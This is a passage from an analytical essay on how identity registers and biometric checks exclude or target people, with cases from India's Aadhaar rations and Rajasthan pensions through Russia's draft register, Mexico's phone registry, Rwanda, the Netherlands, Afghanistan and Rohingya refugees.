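The reply is convincing about July 2017, but it does not resolve that doubt. The clean-slate estimate is an extrapolation, and the state did not try the policy again until August 2018, after the surveys had ended. The evidence of harm is much stronger than the evidence of any lasting saving, and the two sides largely agree about the harm.

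### Deleted ration cards

A family that fails a fingerprint check may still get its grain the next month, but if officials cancel its ration card, it has no ration record to authenticate against.

Between October 2016 and May 2018, Jharkhand deleted 144,161 ration cards in ten districts, or 6% of the total there. That was three times the share it had deleted in the previous two years. In March 2017, the state's chief secretary announced that cards without an Aadhaar number would become void. Muralidharan and colleagues found that 36% of the cards not linked to an Aadhaar number were deleted, compared with 2% of linked cards.

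The state listed the cancellation of "fake" cards among its achievements. The Wire reported that officials had cancelled 213 of the 3,901 cards in the study's sample, and that only 26 of the 213 were fake. The other 88% belonged to real households. Not all of these households were necessarily entitled to grain, but Drèze and his co-authors argue that most were, since most rural households in Jharkhand qualify. They say the state did not tell people it was cancelling their cards. This part of the study is descriptive, so it cannot show exactly how many cancellations the Aadhaar deadline caused.

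One of the cancelled cards belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old who died in September 2017. Neighbours and activists said she had been asking for rice. The government blamed malaria, but the state's food minister confirmed that the family had lost its card because it was not linked to Aadhaar.

Deletions like these also make official savings figures hard to trust, because a cancelled card saves the same amount of money whether its owner was real or invented. Officials in Jharkhand often cited lower grain deliveries as proof of lower leakage, and only the household survey showed that part of the drop was food families had gone without. Any estimate of what Aadhaar has saved, including the $10 billion a year quoted by the UK government, needs to be checked against household surveys in the same way.

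### Face checks for mothers and pensioners

India has since moved from fingerprints to face recognition. In July 2025 the central government made a face check compulsory for take-home rations, the food that pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children receive from village childcare centres called anganwadis. A woman must first register by entering a password sent to the phone number linked to her Aadhaar. An anganwadi worker then photographs her with a government phone app, Poshan Tracker, and software compares the picture with her Aadhaar photograph.

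The Ministry of Women and Child Development's *Digital Technologies in ICDS Scheme* (2025), a reply to parliament, states that the face check is meant to ensure that only the registered beneficiary receives the ration. According to the Press Information Bureau, anganwadis previously had no system for authenticating beneficiaries, and workers had to keep 11 paper registers. The ministry has added an offline mode for places with poor signal, and lets women who can't travel nominate someone to collect for them. But the ministry has published no data on how much fraud the face check has prevented, according to *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026).

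By the end of December 2025, about 27.9 million of 47.3 million eligible people had received rations through the face check. The Deccan Herald reported that the ministry put the share at 52.68%, although the two counts give 59%. Rizwan describes the rest as locked out, but the figures don't establish this, because some may have received food without a scan and many centres in Jharkhand had no food to hand out for two months.

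Still, the interviews show how the check fails. A 26-year-old mother in Jharkhand no longer resembled the Aadhaar photograph taken when she was 18, and the phone that would have received her password was with her husband in Delhi. Officials removed her from the rolls. A pregnant woman in Bihar went without rations for four months. She travelled to a government office twice to update her photograph and was told both times that the server was down. She expected to fail again after the birth, when her face would have changed once more.

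In February 2026 the ministry let pregnant and nursing women register with other documents, such as a voter card, if a supervisor approves, but according to Rizwan they still have to pass the face check. The checks now extend to children aged three to six. Decode's *India's Facial Recognition Drive On Hungry Children Is Erasing Them* (2026) describes a four-year-old who attends her anganwadi every morning but does not appear in the app.

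By June 2026 the official match rate had risen to 97.87%, which left 932,322 people unmatched. Rates ranged from 99.94% in Karnataka to 74.99% in Arunachal Pradesh, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). Two members of parliament asked how many people had missed food because of the checks, but the ministry did not give a number.

The match rate cannot be used to estimate that number, because it also rises when people who fail are removed from the list. Anganwadi workers told Rizwan that supervisors pressed them to show 100% on a dashboard, and often told them to replace women who kept failing with women who could pass. The June rate covers 43.7 million active beneficiaries, 3.6 million fewer than the eligible total six months earlier. Some or all of the difference could be due to children growing too old for the scheme or a change in definitions. One supervisor also warned workers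 that future supplies would depend on the number of people authenticated by face. Jharkhand tried something similar with grain in 2017. In December 2025, six anganwadi unions in Maharashtra challenged the face checks in the state's high court.

Rajasthan uses biometrics to confirm once a year that its pensioners are alive. It has reason to check, because the Comptroller and Auditor General of India found that the state had paid double pensions to people without unique IDs. Officials turned to face checks partly because old people's fingerprints wear down. They tested the pension app on 15 to 20 people before launching it in 2023.

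Between January and April 2025, 76.27% of fingerprint checks and 69.11% of face checks succeeded in the department that runs the pensions, according to the Pulitzer Center. These figures also cover other schemes, such as scholarships, and count attempts, not people. The same people are likely to fail repeatedly. If failures were random, about 97% of people would pass a face check within three tries. Ghisi Devi, who is about 90 and bedridden, could not use a fingerprint scanner because her fingers are too bent, and was too hard of hearing to follow the instruction to blink at the camera. The software recognised her only after her grandson carried her outside into the sun.

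Passwords sent by phone worked more than 90% of the time. Officials rejected them because relatives could keep collecting a dead person's pension until the next annual check. That risk is real, but to prevent a few months of overpayment, the state uses biometric matching that can stop a living person's income.

Many people are at risk. In January 2025, 1.8 million of Rajasthan's 9.1 million pensioners had not been verified (Mathrani, 2025, *Over 1.8 Million Pensioners Remain Unverified in Raj*). In March 2026, with the deadline approaching, Patrika reported that about 137,000 of the 595,000 pensioners in Jaipur district were still unverified. Neither figure shows how many had tried and failed, had yet to try, or had died.

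### Uganda's missing cards and wrong birthdays

In Uganda, people tend to drop out before they reach a scanner. The law requires the national ID (Ndaga Muntu) for public services, including a cash grant for older people called SAGE. But only 27.4 million of 45.9 million Ugandans were on the register in October 2025, according to The Observer. A mass enrolment drive has narrowed the gap. In September 2026 the Initiative for Social and Economic Rights, a Ugandan campaign group, put the number still unregistered at 10 million (*Centre Human Rights in Uganda's Digital National Identification System*, 2026). Another 5.4 million printed cards were uncollected.

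Mistakes on the card can be as serious as having no card, because SAGE depends on age. At least 43,000 older people have complained that a wrong date of birth is keeping them off the grant, according to allAfrica's *43,000 Elderly Ugandans Locked Out of Sage Benefits Over National ID Errors* (2026). About 318,000 people receive the grant, out of 2.4 million potential beneficiaries by the programme head's count. The complaints cover only about 2% of those who miss out, so correcting every card would still leave most older Ugandans without the grant. ISER says that correcting an error can cost up to 200,000 shillings (about $57), or nearly a million if it requires a formal change of name, in a country where 7 million people live on less than about a dollar a day.

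ISER and two other groups took the government to the High Court in April 2022, arguing that the ID requirement violated older people's rights to health and social security, according to Privacy International's *ISER & Others v Attorney General of Uganda & Another*. Unwanted Witness, one of the three, said in a statement that they wanted the court to make the government accept other forms of identification. The government replied that registration was open to everyone regardless of age, Biometric Update reported. The Attorney General asked the court to dismiss the case, saying there was no other credible way to authenticate people, according to the Daily Monitor's *AG asks court to dismiss petition against use of national IDs*.

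In June 2025 the court left the requirement in place, reasoning that Ndaga Muntu is not a digital ID system because it works mainly offline, according to an article by the group GlobalSouth.AI. The article, *The Ghost in the Machine*, objects that eligibility still depends on a central register. The objection is sound, because an old woman whose card shows the wrong birth date is turned away just as she would be after a failed scan. By October 2026 the ministry that runs SAGE was asking Parliament for help because some people with wrong birth dates could not afford to correct them.

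## Can an identity number be used to cut a person off?

Most of the people in the last section lost food or money because of errors, or because whoever wrote the rules had not thought about them. A state can also cut people off on purpose, and officials in China, Russia and Mexico have done so since 2022.

If a bank, a phone company and a border post each keep their own list, an official has to persuade all three to shut somebody out. If they instead look the person up in the same central record before serving them, the official only has to change one entry. Biometrics also help keep the person out, by making it hard to come back under another name.

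Using an identity number to cut a person off requires a central record, services that check it each time they deal with someone, and an order or standing rule about whose entry to change. The checks have to be live because a shop that works from last month's printed list will go on serving a person whose entry changed this morning.

### Red health codes in Henan

Several rural banks in China's Henan province stopped cash withdrawals in April 2022 after a shareholder fled. Hundreds of depositors travelled or planned to travel to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to try to get their savings back. In June their health codes turned red, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*.

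During the Covid pandemic, Chinese cities controlled movement with health codes, which were coloured badges in a phone app. People scanned a code at the entrance to a building or station and could enter if their badge was green. A red badge marked its holder as a health risk, so depositors already in Zhengzhou could not travel or move around the city.

The city's discipline inspectors later counted 1,317 depositors with red codes. Of these, 446 had scanned a site code in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were outside Henan, and their codes turned red when they scanned Zhengzhou site codes that other people had shared with them, according to Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*. Since neither health nor location explains the red codes, somebody must have supplied a list of the banks' customers.

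Two officials on the city's Covid task force made the decision, one of them a senior figure in the local Communist Party's politics and law commission. Three other people carried it out. One of the five was an executive at a data company, according to Caixin Global's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China's Health Code System* (2022). A red code made it harder both to withdraw money and to protest. Caixin describes the aim as stopping withdrawals, while Zhang, writing in the South China Morning Post, describes it as preventing protests.

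The inspectors announced the punishments on 22 June. They removed the senior official from his post and demoted his deputy. Legal experts told Sixth Tone that nobody had settled who was liable for the invasion of privacy. By 8 July some depositors' codes had turned red again, according to *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (Feng, 2022). Depositors were complaining to the city government whose officials had misused the codes, and a city hotline confirmed that the authorities had received reports of the problem.

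China stopped requiring health codes in most places in December 2022, when it gave up its zero-Covid policy, so officials can no longer use this particular tool.

### Russia's draft register

Officials in Henan abused a system built for something else, whereas Russia has written the restrictions into law. In 2022 a man who ignored a mobilisation summons risked at most a fine of 3,000 roubles. In April 2023 Russia added an article on "temporary measures" to its law on military duty to make people report, and that October it raised the maximum fine tenfold, according to Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as 'nonsense.'* (2026).

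The measures depend on a new electronic register of summonses. EUAA's *Delivery of conscription summonses*, from the European Union's asylum agency, sets out the legal sequence:

1. An enlistment office enters a summons in the register. From that day the man may not leave Russia.
2. Seven days later, the law treats the summons as delivered.
3. If he has not reported within 20 days of the date on the summons, he may not register as an entrepreneur, register property or a vehicle, take out a loan, or drive.

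A man can therefore lose the right to leave the country a week before the law treats him as informed. EUAA reports that hospitals, educational institutions and the Interior Ministry supply data to the register, and that border officials check it.

Enlistment offices could keep men in the country for longer by setting a distant reporting date, until an amendment in November 2025 limited the date to 30 days ahead. But the offices have worked all year round since January 2026, and any notice now triggers the exit ban at any time, even if it only asks a man to update his details, according to Meduza's *Russia has shifted to a year-round conscription system* (2026).

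For a long time, enforcement lagged far behind the law. The lawyer Artem Klyga said in December 2025 that most people who received summonses could still leave the country without trouble. The other bans were hardly enforced. Meduza's *Russia's conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025) reports that one man was notified in November that he was under restrictions but went on taking out loans. Russia had the central record and the legal order, but Klyga explained that nobody had written the rules for activating these bans.

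Complaints about blocked exits surged in March 2026, once the register was fully running. The rights project Idite Lesom heard from 73 conscripts who tried to leave Russia directly between 18 and 31 August, and border guards turned back 23 of them, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media's *Russian Conscripts Increasingly Blocked From Leaving the Country, Rights Group Reports*. Another 11 tried to go through Belarus, and seven failed. In April, guards had stopped a conscript from St Petersburg on that route, which a group of conscientious objectors took as evidence that the two countries had begun to share data.

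These figures probably overstate how often the ban works. Men wrote to the project because they already had a summons or expected trouble, and those who left easily had no reason to write. Even so, about two thirds of the men who wrote got across the direct border. One of them entered Kazakhstan by land despite an exit ban and other restrictions.

The state has since looked for other places to check men's military papers. In a letter of 15 September 2026, the Federal Notary Chamber said notaries may refuse to handle a mortgage, property sale or business registration for men aged 18 to 30 who are liable for the draft and can't show military registration papers, according to The Moscow Times' *Нотариусов обязали проверять воинский учет россиян призывного возраста* (2026). In October, Interior Ministry materials indicated that officials could also reject a passport application from a man of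 draft age who has no military ID, according to Meduza's *Russian men of draft age could be denied passports for foreign travel* (2026). Both measures rely on the man to produce a document, so they can work even where the register is not connected to other systems.

### Mexico's phone lines

Mexico has cut off far more phone lines than Russia has stopped travellers, but it doesn't single out the lines' owners by name. Since January 2026 it has required every mobile number to be linked to an identified person, through the CURP population code or another official document. The government says this will reduce extortion and fraud, which criminals often commit from anonymous lines. It originally warned that it could suspend any line not linked by 30 June.

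Phone companies already knew who their contract customers were, and the regulator let them link those customers' lines to their identity numbers (CURP) without asking them. Some customers learned of the link from a message, according to *Hola, tu línea ya está vinculada a tu CURP* (Gutiérrez, 2026). The threat of suspension therefore fell on prepaid users. Days before the deadline, the regulator postponed it and staggered registration, according to El Financiero's *Registro de líneas móviles en México* (2026).

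The new calendar set deadlines by the last digit of the phone number, starting in August with numbers ending in 0. Of the roughly 12.27 million lines in that group, 78.9% were linked by the deadline, which left some 2.6 million to lose service, according to El Financiero's *¿'Rebelión' en el registro de líneas móviles?* (2026). Some customers blamed faults in the companies' registration platforms, and the regulator expected to reconnect most of the lines within days. Customers with a suspended line can still call emergency and public-help numbers and receive earthquake alerts, according to Cuarto Poder's *Estas líneas deben registrarse antes del 30 de noviembre* (2026).

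By 5 December 2026, people and companies had linked 107.8 million lines, or 89.9% of the regulator's target, according to El Imparcial's *CRT reporta 107,828,727 líneas celulares vinculadas en México al 5 de diciembre* (2026). About 12 million lines remained, but not all of them had lost service, because the deadlines had only reached numbers ending in 7. Five days after their deadline, 80.8% of those numbers were linked. That was barely above the rate for the first batch, even though other people had been losing service for three months.

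The 89.9% figure excludes about 25 million lines that the regulator removed from the total as disused. The linked lines are only 69% of the 157.1 million active lines that a consultancy counted at mid-year. Many of the remaining lines may well be spare SIM cards that nobody wanted to register. The country had 7.6 million fewer lines in September than in January, according to El Financiero's *Registro móvil golpea a Telcel, AT&T y Movistar* (2026), but nobody has shown how many people this left without a phone.

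Service returns as soon as the owner links the line, but this is a harder step for someone who objects to being identified. One person won a temporary court order against the requirement, but a higher court revoked it in March 2026 because it found that halting the requirement would harm the public interest, especially the search for missing people. Biometric Update's *Mexico court clears path for mandatory phone registry linked to biometric CURP* reports that the ruling does not bind anyone else.

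The suspensions reported so far have followed a schedule and have not targeted individuals. But the finished register will show which phone lines belong to which person, and an official would need that information to silence someone.

### When the record is wrong in Britain

Since 2014, British governments have tried to make life difficult for people in the country illegally by making it hard for them to work or use services. Migrants who are there legally can do both by proving their status. The Home Office now issues this proof only as an eVisa, an online record with no physical card as a back-up.

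A legal resident whose eVisa is missing or wrong faces barriers that the government meant for people without legal status. They may be unable to take a job, open a bank account, rent privately, claim public funds, get free care from the National Health Service or hold a driving licence, according to the press summary of the Administrative Court's judgment in *R (BSC and Suarez) v SSHD* (2026). The two claimants had trouble confirming their status for some time. Their problems were over before the judgment, but both sides accepted that the case mattered to others.

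They argued first that the regulations let the Home Secretary issue the proof in physical or electronic form, so a policy of never considering a physical one was unlawful. Public bodies may not rule out in advance the use of a discretion that the law requires them to exercise. Mr Justice Eyre answered that the discretion was about whether to give someone proof at all, and that issuing it electronically was one permitted way of using the power.

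Their other argument was that the policy was irrational, because every digital system fails sometimes and the failures cause hardship. The judge accepted that they cause hardship, but the Home Office had taken steps to help people whose records failed, and he found that there could be "legitimately different views" about whether it needed a back-up as well. Irrationality is hard to prove, so a policy can survive this kind of challenge even if its system still locks out some of the people it is meant to serve. The judge dismissed the whole claim on 30 March 2026, so the online-only policy stands.

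A physical card would have helped the claimants because it keeps working when the central record is wrong. It would also keep working for someone whose status the government had just withdrawn, at least until a clerk checked the record, so a state that wants to be able to cut people off quickly has a reason to avoid such back-ups.

### How automatic is it?

It is tempting to call this kind of control automatic, but the amount of human decision varies a good deal.

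| Case | Who decided | When it took effect | How access came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henan health codes | Two city officials, with a list of depositors | On scanning a Zhengzhou site code | Codes cleared, but some turned red again |
| Russian exit ban | An enlistment office issues the notice, and the law adds the ban | The same day in law, unevenly in practice | The man reports, or complains |
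| Mexican phone lines | The regulator, by last digit | About seven weeks after the original deadline | The owner links the line |
| Faulty British eVisa | Nobody | At the next status check | Somebody corrects the record |

In Henan, people picked the targets. In Russia, an official still issues each notice but doesn't have to decide whether the man deserves an exit ban, because every notice carries one. In Mexico, nobody considers the individual case. This kind of automation moves the decision from the person handling a case to whoever writes the rule. Millions of people can then be restricted with little effort, and no official has to look at a case before the restriction begins.

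Russia's system took years to build. The law passed in April 2023, the first recorded exit ban came in September 2025, and wide enforcement began in March 2026. Once the system worked, it could be very fast. One man checked the register before a flight from Moscow to Yerevan and found no ban. Guards stopped him at passport control, and when he checked again minutes later, the register listed a ban.

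People with access to the system can also make exceptions. In December 2025 the Russian investigative outlet iStories reported on a hack of the company that developed the register. According to Meduza, the report revealed that the system lets someone quietly delete the records of chosen men, cancel their summonses and hide them from conscription lists. It is unclear whom the military wants to protect.

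An error in a register can cut a person off, just as a deliberate order can. UNN's *В России начали ограничивать выезд запасников за границу по решениям военкоматов* (2026) describes a 24-year-old reservist from the Rostov region who answered a summons in November 2025 but was officially recorded in the register as having failed to appear. He learned of the resulting exit ban at the airport in Krasnodar. The law was designed to punish people who refuse a summons, but it affected him in the same way as a clerical error in Uganda's identity register.

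Undoing a restriction can take longer than imposing it. A conscript from Novosibirsk persuaded his enlistment office to lift his ban, but border guards, whose system had evidently not been updated, could still see it and stopped him again two days later. Complaints sometimes succeed, according to Conflict Intelligence Team's *Mobilization briefs*, but by then a man may already have missed his flight. Getting help has also become harder. In September 2026, rights activists reported that notaries in Moscow and the Samara region had begun refusing to draw up the powers of attorney that let someone else deal with an enlistment office for a conscript.

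## How have identity records been used against particular groups?

Officials in Henan cut off depositors because of what they might do, and Russia restricts conscripts to enforce a duty. States have also used identity records against people because of their ancestry, ethnicity or former job. A state can refuse to register a group, which leaves its members unable to prove who they are. It can register them and record which group they belong to. Or it can build a register for ordinary purposes and then lose it or hand it over to someone hostile.

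The evidence is easiest to interpret when a clerk refuses someone an identity card, because the refusal is itself the harm. It is harder to establish that a gunman used a register to find his victim, because he might have known where to look from another source.

### Refusing people a record

Kenyans apply for an identity card at 18 and need it to vote, open a bank account or register a phone line. Most applicants show a birth certificate and a parent's card. Nubians, whose ancestors came from Sudan to serve in Britain's colonial army, and ethnic Somalis have also had to go before vetting committees, which could ask for a grandparent's papers. A person's name, religion or home district was enough to send them to a committee. The vetting does harm because the committee can withhold the card.

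Vetting clearly delayed these applicants, but how many never got a card is much less certain, because official figures leave out people who gave up or never applied. In February 2025 President William Ruto ordered an end to the extra vetting in border counties.

Kenya has been digitising its records. A 2018 law provided for a database of biometrics, DNA and GPS coordinates. After several court challenges, the country is now on its third version of a digital ID. Agathis points out in *DNA and GPS Coordinates, Please* that discriminatory rules already in force can keep people out of any such system. People whose births were not registered may face fees, travel costs and demands to prove their parents' citizenship.

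Other Kenyans were refused identity cards because they had been registered as refugees. During droughts, Somali Kenyans living near the Dadaab refugee camps registered to get food and medical care, and many registered their children too. When the children grew up and applied for identity cards, a fingerprint search found them in the refugee records and officials rejected them as foreigners. Haki na Sheria, a legal aid group in the region, has estimated that about 40,000 people were affected. The fingerprint matches were correct. The harm came from the label "refugee" and from letting the identity card office search a database built for distributing aid. Because officials gave the match as the reason for refusal, the evidence that the refugee records caused the refusals is very strong.

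The Dominican Republic reopened the records of people it had already registered. Its constitution had long given nationality to everyone born in the country except the children of diplomats and of foreigners "in transit". In September 2013 the Constitutional Court ruled that "in transit" covered migrants without legal residence, and applied this to births as far back as 1929. The case concerned Juliana Deguis Pierre, born in 1984 to Haitian parents, who had a Dominican birth certificate and had applied for an identity card. The court ordered the electoral board, which runs the civil registry, to search the registry for other people born to migrants without legal residence.

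By common estimates, the ruling put the nationality of more than 200,000 people in doubt, nearly all of them of Haitian descent. Officials could find them because birth entries record the parents' names and papers. The register let the state apply a new reading of the law to 84 years of births, though it did not cause the policy.

### Writing the group into the record

The United States tried to use identity papers to single out Chinese people before it had a reliable way to identify anyone. After the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882, Chinese labourers who wanted to visit home needed certificates to get back in. According to *Three Pillars of Identity Intelligence* (Ballard, 2026), a history published in a CIA journal, Congress in 1888 required all Chinese people in California to hold a certificate with personal details and a three-dollar photograph. White Californians had insisted that they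 could not otherwise tell Chinese people apart. The system worked badly, partly because officials took bribes.

South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 assigned every resident a race. A 1952 law made African men, and later women, carry a "reference book", or pass, containing a photograph, an employer's signature and any permission to be in a town. Police could arrest an African who failed to produce it. The sociologist Michael Savage counted more than 17 million arrests and prosecutions under the pass laws between 1916 and 1984.

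In apartheid South Africa, race determined who had to carry a pass book, and where that person could live depended on the book's employment and residence entries. The book was a direct cause of this control because the law defined the offence in terms of the document. The historian Keith Breckenridge has shown that the government's fingerprint bureau fell hopelessly behind with its filing, but the system kept going because police could read the book on the spot. Police in Xinjiang, China, now have both street checks and a working database.

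In the 1930s, Belgian colonial officials in Rwanda began issuing identity cards that labelled each holder Hutu, Tutsi or Twa, and Rwanda kept the label after independence. During the genocide of 1994, soldiers and militiamen at roadblocks demanded people's cards and killed those labelled Tutsi. The government had announced in 1990 that it would remove ethnicity from the cards, but it had not done so when the killing began.

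Rwanda's identity cards mattered most among strangers. In her history of the genocide for Human Rights Watch, Alison Des Forges described how neighbours and local officials identified Tutsi in their own communities without needing to see a card. Militiamen sometimes killed people with Hutu cards because they thought they looked Tutsi. At many roadblocks, militiamen clearly used the cards to choose whom to kill, but nobody knows how many of the more than half a million dead would have survived without them.

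Agathis cites the Rwandan and Nazi genocides as the worst distortion of registration, but also calls digital infrastructure "an ethically neutral technology". It is hard to accept that every part of a register is neutral. A field for ethnicity helps little in paying pensions or issuing driving licences, but it saves a hostile official most of the work of sorting people by ethnicity.

Leaving ethnicity out of identity records gives limited protection, because other details can reveal it. Afghan officials could infer ethnicity from a person's mother tongue and the names of their father and grandfather, according to Privacy International's *Afghanistan*. Polity's *Biometric IDs are being rolled out in Africa* (2026) reports that authorities in Sudan and Ethiopia have used surnames, addresses and religion in the same way. Aadhaar records neither caste nor religion, but many Indian surnames suggest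 both.

### The Dutch population register

Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities kept a card for each resident, recording their religion and other details. After Germany invaded in May 1940, Jacob Lentz, the civil servant in charge of the registers, designed an identity card that was unusually hard to forge. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to register, and about 160,000 people did so, including some with only one or two Jewish grandparents. Officials could check these declarations against the municipal cards.

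About 102,000 of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, or 73%, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Many writers have blamed the Dutch registers for the gap, though the Germans also ordered Jews to register in Belgium and occupied France. Historians such as Bob Moore and Hans Blom also point to other differences. The Netherlands had a civilian Nazi administration in which the SS was powerful, Dutch officials and police largely cooperated, escape from the country was hard, and deportations began before many organised hiding places existed.

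Marnix Croes and Peter Tammes found that the share of Jews who survived the Holocaust varied widely between Dutch municipalities. The municipalities kept the same kind of records, so registration can't explain those differences. It probably does partly explain why a smaller share survived in the Netherlands than in Belgium or France, because a complete register and a card that was difficult to forge made it harder to hide. No study has measured how much of the gap it explains.

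In March 1943, members of the resistance risked their lives to set fire to the Amsterdam registry. The fire destroyed only some of the registry's cards, and the mass deportations had begun eight months earlier.

### What the Taliban inherited

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they took over a government that foreign donors had equipped with biometric systems. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* examined six of these systems in March 2022. Paul Rimmer, a former deputy chief of Britain's Defence Intelligence, returned to the question for the British government in *The Independent Policy Review* (2025).

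| System | What it held | Evidence that the Taliban have it |
|---|---|---|
| National identity card (e-Tazkira) | Biometrics, ethnicity, religion, tribe, profession | Rimmer reports a belief that it passed to them |
| US military database (ABIS) | Biometrics of at least 2.5 million people | They captured handheld scanners, but most of the data was on remote servers |
| Police and army biometrics (AABIS) | Biometrics of soldiers, police and criminal suspects | Unknown in 2022; Rimmer reports a belief that it passed to them |
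| Army and police payroll (APPS) | About half a million records, with relatives and tribal elders | Disputed |
| Intelligence agency payroll | Biometrics and staff details | A former official said they seized equipment |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' biometrics, home addresses and cars | Judges believe so |

The payroll database is the most important of these, because being in it identifies someone as a soldier or police officer. Two accounts differ on whether the Taliban have it, and neither is conclusive. Rimmer lists it among the databases they are believed to hold, but takes his description of it from a magazine article published in August 2021. Seven months later, a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access to it a week before Kabul fell, and that technology officers believed the United States had removed the servers.

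More is known about the handheld scanners. The Intercept reported at the time that the Taliban had seized them, and Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan's highly detailed biometric databases* said that the scanners gave only limited access to data. Even limited access could be serious within one district. US military personnel told Human Rights Watch that a device could store several thousand profiles, including which US agency a person had worked for.

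The Taliban have tried to search people's biometrics. A former military commander said the Taliban held him for 12 days in November 2021, took his fingerprints and scanned his irises. They told him they would kill him if the scan showed he had been in the military. It found no match, although he had served, so either the records they searched did not include him or the search did not work.

The evidence for successful searches is weaker. A post in a Telegram group for judges described the arrest of a judge at a passport office in Bamiyan, and members of the group said he had been identified by his fingerprints. Another judge said Taliban members searched for her at her mother's house, an address she believed was recorded only in the Supreme Court's payroll. Someone could have informed on either judge. In the clearest biometric case, in 2016, Taliban fighters stopped a bus in Kunduz and used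 a fingerprint scanner to pick out soldiers.

The evidence that the Taliban used ordinary personnel files is stronger than the evidence that they used biometric data. Earlier work by Human Rights Watch, cited by Rimmer, documented that between August and October 2021 the Taliban used employment records to find former members of the security forces, then arrested and executed them. They identified these people by their employer, which required no biometric match.

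### How much difference did the data make?

In February 2022, someone at Britain's Ministry of Defence wrongly disclosed details of about 18,800 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, along with details of their family members. The ministry found out 18 months later, when an anonymous user posted ten of the names on Facebook. A court then banned anyone from mentioning the leak or the ban itself. The list held no biometrics, but it was dangerous because it suggested that the people on it had links to British forces, even though officials had found more than 15,700 of the applicants ineligible.

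Rimmer concluded that the list was unlikely to add much to the Taliban's knowledge. They already had the old government's files, and people's neighbours usually knew who had worked for it. He found little evidence of a consistent campaign against former officials by spring 2025, and thought the Taliban were more concerned with current opponents. The court lifted its ban in July 2025, after his review (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025).

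The Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2026) reports that the United Nations recorded 218 killings of former Afghan officials and members of the security forces between August 2021 and June 2023, then 41 over six quarters between July 2023 and September 2025. The Taliban presumably still had whatever files they had inherited, so access to data alone can't explain the change. But the decline doesn't show that the data was harmless, because the people easiest to find may already have fled or died, and the UN's counts are probably too low.

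MPs challenged Rimmer's conclusions in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). An interviewee had told him that a campaign of deliberate killing was under way, but he could not corroborate the details. He also acknowledged that he had not assessed groups such as drivers and mechanics separately. In a survey of 231 people whose data had leaked, 49 said that a colleague or relative had been killed. The Home Office notes that these reports are unverified, cover about 1% of those affected and do not show that the leak caused any death.

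Rimmer thought one more list would make little difference to the Taliban because they had already inherited so much data. He was probably right, but his reasoning offers no reassurance about the original files.

Whether or not the Taliban can search the records, fear of them has harmed Afghans. Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* describes a woman who never stayed anywhere for more than two weeks. A year after the takeover, tens of thousands of people were still hiding, including former officials, judges and activists.

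### Why a register outlives its government

A government can pass laws limiting who may see a register, but its successor inherits the data and can repeal or ignore those laws. Afghanistan had no data protection law, and Human Rights Watch accepts that even a good one would not have guaranteed the data's safety. The designers of a register therefore have to consider future governments they can't foresee, as well as the current one.

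In Afghanistan, a former deputy commander listed himself as a farmer when he applied for his e-Tazkira, the electronic national identity card, and five judges also hid their profession. This could protect them from a search by occupation, but not from a fingerprint match against a payroll that recorded their real jobs.

Destroying a register takes time. Britain allowed two months to destroy its small National Identity Register in peacetime. Afghan military units burned papers and tried to wreck computers as the Taliban advanced, but Rimmer found that payroll, pension, bank and medical records still passed to the Taliban.

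A new ruler also needs people who can run the system. Ballard argues that identity records are useful for intelligence only if they have fixed identifiers, a good way of retrieving information and a capable bureaucracy. This may partly explain why the Taliban seem unable to make full use of what they seized. They detained two senior employees of a company that had maintained one of the systems to force the company to keep maintaining it, but the company refused. The need for skilled staff is a weak safeguard, since a government can eventually train or hire its own technicians.

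Records can also pass to a new ruler without any fighting. In October 2025 Taliban representatives took control of Afghanistan's consulate in Bonn, which probably gave them the personal data of Afghans abroad, some of whom are at risk. According to Afghanistan International's *Taliban Gains Access To Sensitive Afghan Citizens Data At Bonn Consulate* (2025), Germany did not stop the handover, although Afghan diplomats and human rights advocates had warned against it.

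The best time to prevent such abuse is before anyone collects the data. In September 2026, RAND, an American research institute, warned that biometric and digital identity systems can become tools for targeting people, and said that security agencies should have to justify their need for such systems, and for AI, before acquiring them (Kimery, 2026, *RAND warns security biometrics, digital ID can become tools for targeting*). Such a requirement would have been appropriate for the US military in Afghanistan. One of its guides told commanders to photograph, fingerprint and iris-scan every person living in their area, and to record each person's tribe.

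### Sharing Rohingya records with Myanmar

Rohingya refugees' records went to the government they had fled. Myanmar had denied most Rohingya citizenship for decades, and in 2017 its army drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered the refugees, taking fingerprints and other biometrics. Refugees needed a card from this registration to get aid. In June 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had sent Myanmar details of at least 830,000 people, including photographs and thumbprints, so that Myanmar could decide whom to take back.

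The organisation said that many refugees had not given informed consent. UNHCR replied that staff had asked permission to share the data and told people that refusing would not affect their aid. Even if staff did so every time, a family living on rations might well have doubted that refusing was safe.

Bangladesh's access to a refugee aid register was harmful because it allowed the country to send the register abroad. There is good evidence that Bangladesh sent it to Myanmar, but none that Myanmar has used it to find and hurt a particular person. Few refugees have returned, so the risk lies mostly in the future. It would be greatest for those who went back or had relatives still in Myanmar.

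Myanmar is building a national digital identity system during a civil war. In *Myanmar's digital ID strategy comes amid a fraught landscape*, Liang (2026) reports that the authorities are merging existing registration cards into a system based on unique numbers, with biometrics, smart cards and mobile identity, under a plan that runs to 2030. The existing cards record ethnicity and religion. If the new system includes those fields, officials could use them to search the whole population. Most Rohingya could remain shut out because they lack the citizenship papers the system builds on.

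### People without papers are exposed too

People who appear in no register are also at risk. A person with no birth certificate may be unable to work legally, own property, vote or cross a border, and more than a hundred developing countries lack the means to register births and deaths properly, according to World Bank work that Agathis cites. Governments can also more easily deport people who can't prove where they belong.

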